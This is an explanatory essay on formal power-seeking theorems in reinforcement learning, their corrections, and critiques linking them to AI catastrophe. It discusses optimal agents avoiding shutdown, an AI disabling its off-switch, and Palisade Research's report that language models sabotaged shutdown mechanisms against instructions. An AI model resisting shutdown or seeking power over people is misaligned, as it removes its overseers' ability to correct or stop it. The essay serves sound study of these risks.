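These results hold only in the limit of farsightedness, and only where the paths worth taking finish in end states. Theorem 48 was meant to link POWER to what most goals favour at any discount factor and in any environment that meets the paper's assumptions. It uses the *POWER contribution* of a set of paths $F$, which amounts to

$$\text{POWER}(F,\gamma) = \mu(F,\gamma) \times A(F,\gamma)$$

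where $A$ is the average reward per step that the agent gets on the goals for which a path in $F$ is optimal. In the waiting example with a farsighted agent, waiting contributes $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$ and candy contributes $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$. Together they make up the starting state's POWER of $3/4$.

Theorem 48 starts from the premise that

$$\text{POWER}(F,\gamma) > K\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{max of } |S| \text{ draws from } \mathcal{D}]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}]}\,\text{POWER}(F',\gamma)$$

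where $|S|$ is the number of states, and concludes that $\mu(F,\gamma) > K\,\mu(F',\gamma)$. The proof uses the fact that $A$ can never be lower than the average draw or higher than the expected best of $|S|$ draws. For uniform rewards it therefore lies between $1/2$ and 1. If one next state contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, an optimal policy is at least 50 times as likely to go there.

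Turner explained the bound by comparing it to taxes. In his example, everyone in a city pays between 50 cents and a dollar. If the western half pays $99 in total and the eastern half $1, at least 99 people live in the west and at most two in the east, so the west has at least 49.5 times as many residents. The bound can be loose. In the five-state waiting example, it guarantees only that waiting is at least 1.2 times as likely to be optimal as candy, when the true ratio is 2. If one option's contribution is only 1.1 times as large as another's, the bound doesn't show which is more likely to be optimal.

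In version 1, Turner drew sweeping conclusions from this theorem. He presented it as answering whether most agents acquire resources and avoid shutdown, with an emphatic "yes" to both. He wrote that it implied most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world would have "malign" optimal policies if they were farsighted.

### The correction

Alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed that the theorem did not support this reading. Turner published the correction on 20 December 2019, seventeen days after the paper, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. The problem is that the definition of a POWER contribution already contains $\mu$, the quantity the theorem is supposed to predict. To calculate how much POWER a set of paths contributes, one must first know how often those paths are optimal.

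In the tax example, the inference from receipts to residents is valid, but it is useless if the only way to learn the receipts is to count the residents and multiply. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no mistake in any of the proofs, and the results about end states were unaffected. But the claim that agents tend to go where there is power failed, because a contribution is not the power an agent would have after arriving somewhere.

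Shah illustrated the difference with an example in which most goals favour the less powerful of two states. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school does not rule out college later. Only the careers carry reward, and every way of rewarding them is equally likely. Two times out of three, the best career requires college, and the student goes straight there because trade school would only cause delay. But trade school has more POWER, about $3/4$ against $2/3$ for college, because a patient student can still reach all three careers from there.

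Version 1 already contained an abstract environment of this kind, along with a warning that the POWER of a state differs from the contribution of the paths through it. The stronger conclusions did not account for this difference.

One researcher had objected that instrumental convergence shouldn't depend on the state of the world, presumably because a drive for power ought to operate everywhere. Turner drew on the story to reply that the best action depends on where the agent starts. This seems right, since someone with a helicopter in the garden has no reason to drive to the airport.

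The story also depends on the student knowing exactly which careers are open and how to reach them. Kosoy proposed that a position with routes to most places would be more robust to errors in the agent's model than a direct path to one goal. In a later exchange, Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. The theorems assume perfect knowledge and planning, so they leave out both of these reasons for seeking power.

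### From one distribution to symmetries

At the time of the correction, Turner thought there was "a pretty good chance" of proving that an agent tends to move from wherever it is towards states that give it more control. A year later he had found that this is false in general, whether or not one uses his definition of power. In his counterexample, the agent can enter a dead end, where it stays for ever, or follow a corridor of two states and then choose between two others, where it also stays for ever. On any reasonable view, the corridor offers more control. But if the reward distribution has a long tail of low values, so that most draws are above the mean, more than half of all goals favour the dead end at some discount factors. The dead end repeats a single reward, which is usually above the mean, whereas the corridor's value averages several draws and so tends to be closer to the mean.

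The repairs therefore added conditions under which the claim holds. The revision that added Smith, Shah and Tadepalli as authors dropped Theorem 48 and made the result about end states its main theorem. It also included a proof that, in the limit of farsightedness, a state has at least as much POWER as any state it can reach.

Version 6, in December 2020, removed the circularity by comparing actions through the POWER of the states they lead to. One action seeks more POWER than another if the agent can expect more POWER after taking it, regardless of how often either action is optimal. Turner could then prove that certain features of an environment raise both the POWER an action gives and its chance of being optimal. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and two actions lead to separate sets of end states, the action with strictly more end states gives more POWER and is more likely to be optimal.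 At every discount factor, if the future after one action contains a copy of the future after another, the first action gives at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. These theorems also cover environments where chance affects the outcome of an action, though they still assume that the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The NeurIPS version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) dropped that assumption and relied on symmetries in the environment. In the waiting example, any three different rewards can be assigned to candy, chocolate and hug in six orders. Candy has the highest reward in two of them, and a farsighted agent waits in the other four. Because this holds for any three different rewards, the argument doesn't depend on how likely any particular goal is. In this version, "most reward functions" means that, for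 every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the power-seeking action as favour the alternative. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick a rearrangement at random, but warns that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

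## From the theorems to catastrophe, and the objections

Turner's theorems describe one agent in a small, fully specified environment. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (February 2020), Turner connected them to danger for people, proposing that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An event is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. A reward function is aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future. This definition of alignment depends only on how the AI's behaviour affects people, whatever the AI is trying to do.

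Turner allows exceptions to the conjecture. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal, which values harming people for its own sake, has a catastrophic optimal policy, but not because of power-seeking. An AI could also cause a catastrophe by accident, such as by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. The conjecture covers only what usually makes catastrophic policies optimal in the real world or a comparably complex environment, so an optimal Tic-Tac-Toe player is not a counterexample. Turner also considers only a single capable AI and sets aside the harm that might come from many parties deploying similar systems.

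He derived the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people can still do reasonably well in the long run as long as they keep control of the future. The second is that, evil agents aside, an AI has a reason to take that control away only if it wants power for its own goal. To support the first claim, Turner contrasts people with an imaginary agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. Once anyone ties one, that agent can no longer achieve anything it values. Human values may be hard to write down, but people's ability to achieve them is less fragile, because a bad event in one place rarely stops them from making things better somewhere else. The claim is only about what people are able to achieve, so they could still keep control and use it badly.

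Getting from the theorems to a forecast about real systems takes three premises:

1. For most goals, the optimal policy gains or keeps power.
2. In a shared world, an agent's gain in power costs other people some of theirs.
3. Trained agents behave much like optimal policies for their reward functions.

The conjecture is about optimal policies, so it does not need the premise about training.

When he finished the *Reframing Impact* series at the end of that month, Turner put his credence in the conjecture at 70%. He gave 75% to the claim that powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally produces agents that try to take over the world. He qualified the second figure by noting that the theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments, which is unrealistic for real agents, but he still found them informative and thought there were also strong intuitive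 arguments. The two claims differ enough that the figures don't contradict each other, but one would expect the claim about trained agents to be less certain. Turner's higher figure for it suggests that in 2020 he took the premise about training almost for granted.

### Do most goals favour power?

Readers disagreed about how much the December 2019 work had established. In LessWrong's review of 2019 posts a year later, one reader called the work a formal answer, or at least a major contribution, to a significant debate that had been informal. Another, who understood instrumental convergence well, spent hours on the paper and could not follow it. Turner said that NeurIPS gave the paper two extremely positive reviews and one very negative one, and that the negative review pointed out real shortcomings.

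The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote the most useful of the LessWrong reviews. He thought Turner's notion of power was basically correct, but objected that an MDP treats the whole state of the world as a single object without parts. Such a model can show that many goals favour the same action, but not which features of the world are responsible. Wentworth's example is a strategy game in which players create and destroy units and buildings. Over a long game, nearly everything that matters depends on a few resource counts, because players with enough resources can rebuild anything else. Players who want to control the distant future therefore compete for the same few quantities, whatever their goals. Wentworth thought this dependence on a few quantities determines whether instrumental convergence happens in a given world, and that one could describe it without mentioning agents.

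Turner agreed. He compared his results to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which constrain a group's internal structure given only its size. His theorems likewise let one draw conclusions from summary facts about an environment, but they are of limited use to someone who doesn't know those facts. He hoped that Wentworth's approach would show which kinds of goals lead agents to seek which kinds of resources.

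In 2021 a reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper gave two examples of how much its results depend on the environment. In the first, a car drives down a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which amounts to shutdown. If the agent is farsighted and the rewards are random, four goals in five favour driving on from the first stop, although each move gives up an option and so lowers the agent's POWER. Turner replied, correctly, that under most goals the car still stops somewhere before the end. The second example is a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. To show that most goals favour survival over death, the 2021 theorems require the futures open to a survivor to include a copy of death's future, a single state that lasts for ever. With a random ghost, no survivor can be certain of reaching any particular end state, so there is no such copy. Most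 goals may well favour survival in that game too, but the theorems don't prove it.

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the fullest critique, first in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and then in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Both papers concentrate on the 2021 theorems rather than those of December 2019. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the theorems are mostly results about avoiding shutdown.

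His best example represents shutdown as Dreamland instead of a single "off" state. Dreamland is a large network of states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. Counting end states now gives the opposite answer. If 90 Dreamland states replace the single shutdown square in Russell's 11-state gridworld, 10 of the 100 end states lie outside Dreamland, and entering Dreamland is optimal for 90% of goals.

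Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems can reply in two ways. The defender can accept the result, but then designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, in which case we can't infer much about ordinary shutdown from the number of states either. Telling an agent about Dreamland would not help designers much, since an agent that wants paperclips will find none there, however large Dreamland is. But this answer relies on knowing what the agent wants, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge. The example seriously weakens any argument that only counts states.

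Thorstad also criticises the use of rearranged goals. The 2021 result shows that most rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping options open, but an agent acts on the values it has. Rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Suppose a person can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three quarters of the ways of rearranging that person's values favour one of the three wrongs, but nobody would take this as a reason to expect the person to commit one.

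This objection weakens forecasts about real AI more than it weakens the conjecture, which concerns only unaligned goals. But Turner defines "unaligned" broadly enough that it could easily include an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, Thorstad's example of a harmless mistake. Designers who try to get the goal right may produce many near misses like this and few goals that look random. Thorstad argues that misalignment leads to catastrophe only if it is drastic, so that the AI gives human disempowerment far too little weight or values something else enough to outweigh it. Turner meant the conjecture partly to explain why optimising a flawed goal very hard tends to go badly, which would make some near misses dangerous too. No theorem in any version of the paper settles this, because none describes what near misses are like.

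To show that drastic misalignment is unlikely, Thorstad used a scenario from Russell and asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every human tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a capable AI will fail to *understand* what people want, but it is weak evidence about how an AI would act, since the model was only describing a choice it didn't face.

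Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a qualified defence. He drops the assumption that agents collect discounted reward at every step. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Nobody knows its utility function, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With a little idealisation, survival counts as such a gain in power, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the same result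 as if it were dead.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally probable. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

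The gaps matter less when absolute power is within reach. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects the tendency to be informative about AI with a good chance of near-total control. He expects it to be much less informative about AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control and seeking power is risky and has other downsides. This is probably the most defensible form of the claim that most goals favour power. Tarsney makes clear that he offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random, which is the same limit Thorstad found in the theorems.

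### Does one agent's power cost others theirs?

Version 1 of the power paper left out other agents. It treated the opponent in its Tic-Tac-Toe example as part of the rules, so the theorems do not cover what the opponent loses when the agent gains. The 2021 paper only conjectures that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

In February 2020, Turner made an informal argument about two imagined agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for gaining power. They have identical reward functions but are not allies, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the last cup. Most of the goals Ogre might have require resources. Giant will keep Ogre from using those resources to protect its own power, so Ogre can gain by overthrowing Giant. Turner thought the same reasoning applied to agents that want power only as a means, because they usually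 compete for the same resources.

Power in his sense does not have to work this way. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power plausibly becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions for future work. Thorstad mentions an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. That seems to offer little protection, since an AI could keep people around without leaving them in charge.

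An exchange in the comments made the claim more precise. A reader asked whether pursuing one thing makes everything else worse, or only harder to achieve. If an AI maximises paperclips, then something nobody cares about, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses, should be as likely to rise as to fall. But the number of happy people will probably fall, because people have already arranged the world to keep it high. Turner agreed that an AI pursuing its own goal need not lower every other quantity, but said that it should generally make other goals harder to achieve, which is the loss his conjecture is about.

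Another reader suggested that the same theorems could have been presented as good news. If optimal agents tend to keep their options open, one might expect them to avoid irreversible changes, which is what people worried about side effects want. The reader suspected that many people would have found this reassuring, and concluded that nobody should change their mind much over formal results so open to interpretation. Turner answered with a tree in which utility depends only on the final leaf. At each fork, most goals favour the branch with more leaves, but every policy ends at a leaf, where no options remain. Agents keep their options open for a while and then use them up. He could have added that the theorems concern the agent's own options, which an AI could keep open by disabling its off-switch, leaving its designers unable to use it.

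Turner agreed that the theorems shouldn't change people's minds too much, but for a different reason. He had come to think that focusing on optimal policies was a mistake.

### Do trained agents resemble optimal ones?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued to Turner early on that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and requires infinite computation, so people can learn little from it about agents that anyone could build. For example, the optimal human would probably be born already knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play StarCraft, but could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the game, would not take over the world. He added that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it.

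Turner defended the theorems as a simplified first step. He argued that people can't predict a superintelligent agent's exact plan, but can rule out plans they already see how to improve. If humans can see that most goals are better achieved when the agent stays on, he reasoned, a smarter agent will see it too. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made his own work much less impactful. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than about the reward function used to train it.

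In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of his post on power-seeking. He called the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it was likely to harm readers' intuitions. He objected that the post treats reward as the agent's goal. In many training methods, reward determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, which makes it more like a learning rate than a target. A system rewarded for fetching coffee learns whatever habits and aims the updates happen to strengthen, so in a new situation it need not pursue reward, or even coffee.

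By then he had already published a partial repair. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker one. They consider any process that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces a choice between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the process ends in $A$. The process is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if every setting that favours $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. In that case, among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any setting,

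$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}$$

where $\#$ counts the members of a set. In their Pac-Man example the agent can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders favour death and four favour survival, so $n$ is 2.

The theorem covers learning systems as well as perfect planners. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where deadly traps guard the treasure, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward settings considered, so switching between them cannot redirect it. An algorithm that can reach the neighbouring rooms will leave if a sword there is worth more than the key in the first room, and swapping the two values redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms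 to be easier to redirect, and therefore to produce agents that tend to seek power.

The repair is so broad that its condition also covers processes that aren't seeking anything, such as one that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random, whatever the setting. The result also depends on what a change of setting can redirect. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and four of them are fatal. If a change of setting redirects only the first move, most settings lead to death, but if it redirects the final outcome, most lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli note the difference and regard redirection over final outcomes as the more worrying case. Their claim that real training works this way assumes that advanced systems will pursue internal goals and that different rewards will instil different ones, which they call speculation. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond anything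 they proved. Experiments could at least test the claim, unlike the assumption that trained agents are optimal.

Trained systems do sometimes avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some cases in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. This gives the premise about training some support, since non-optimal systems behaved as most optimal agents would under the theorems. But the rate of sabotage varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, which fits a collection of learned habits at least as well as the steady pursuit of a goal.
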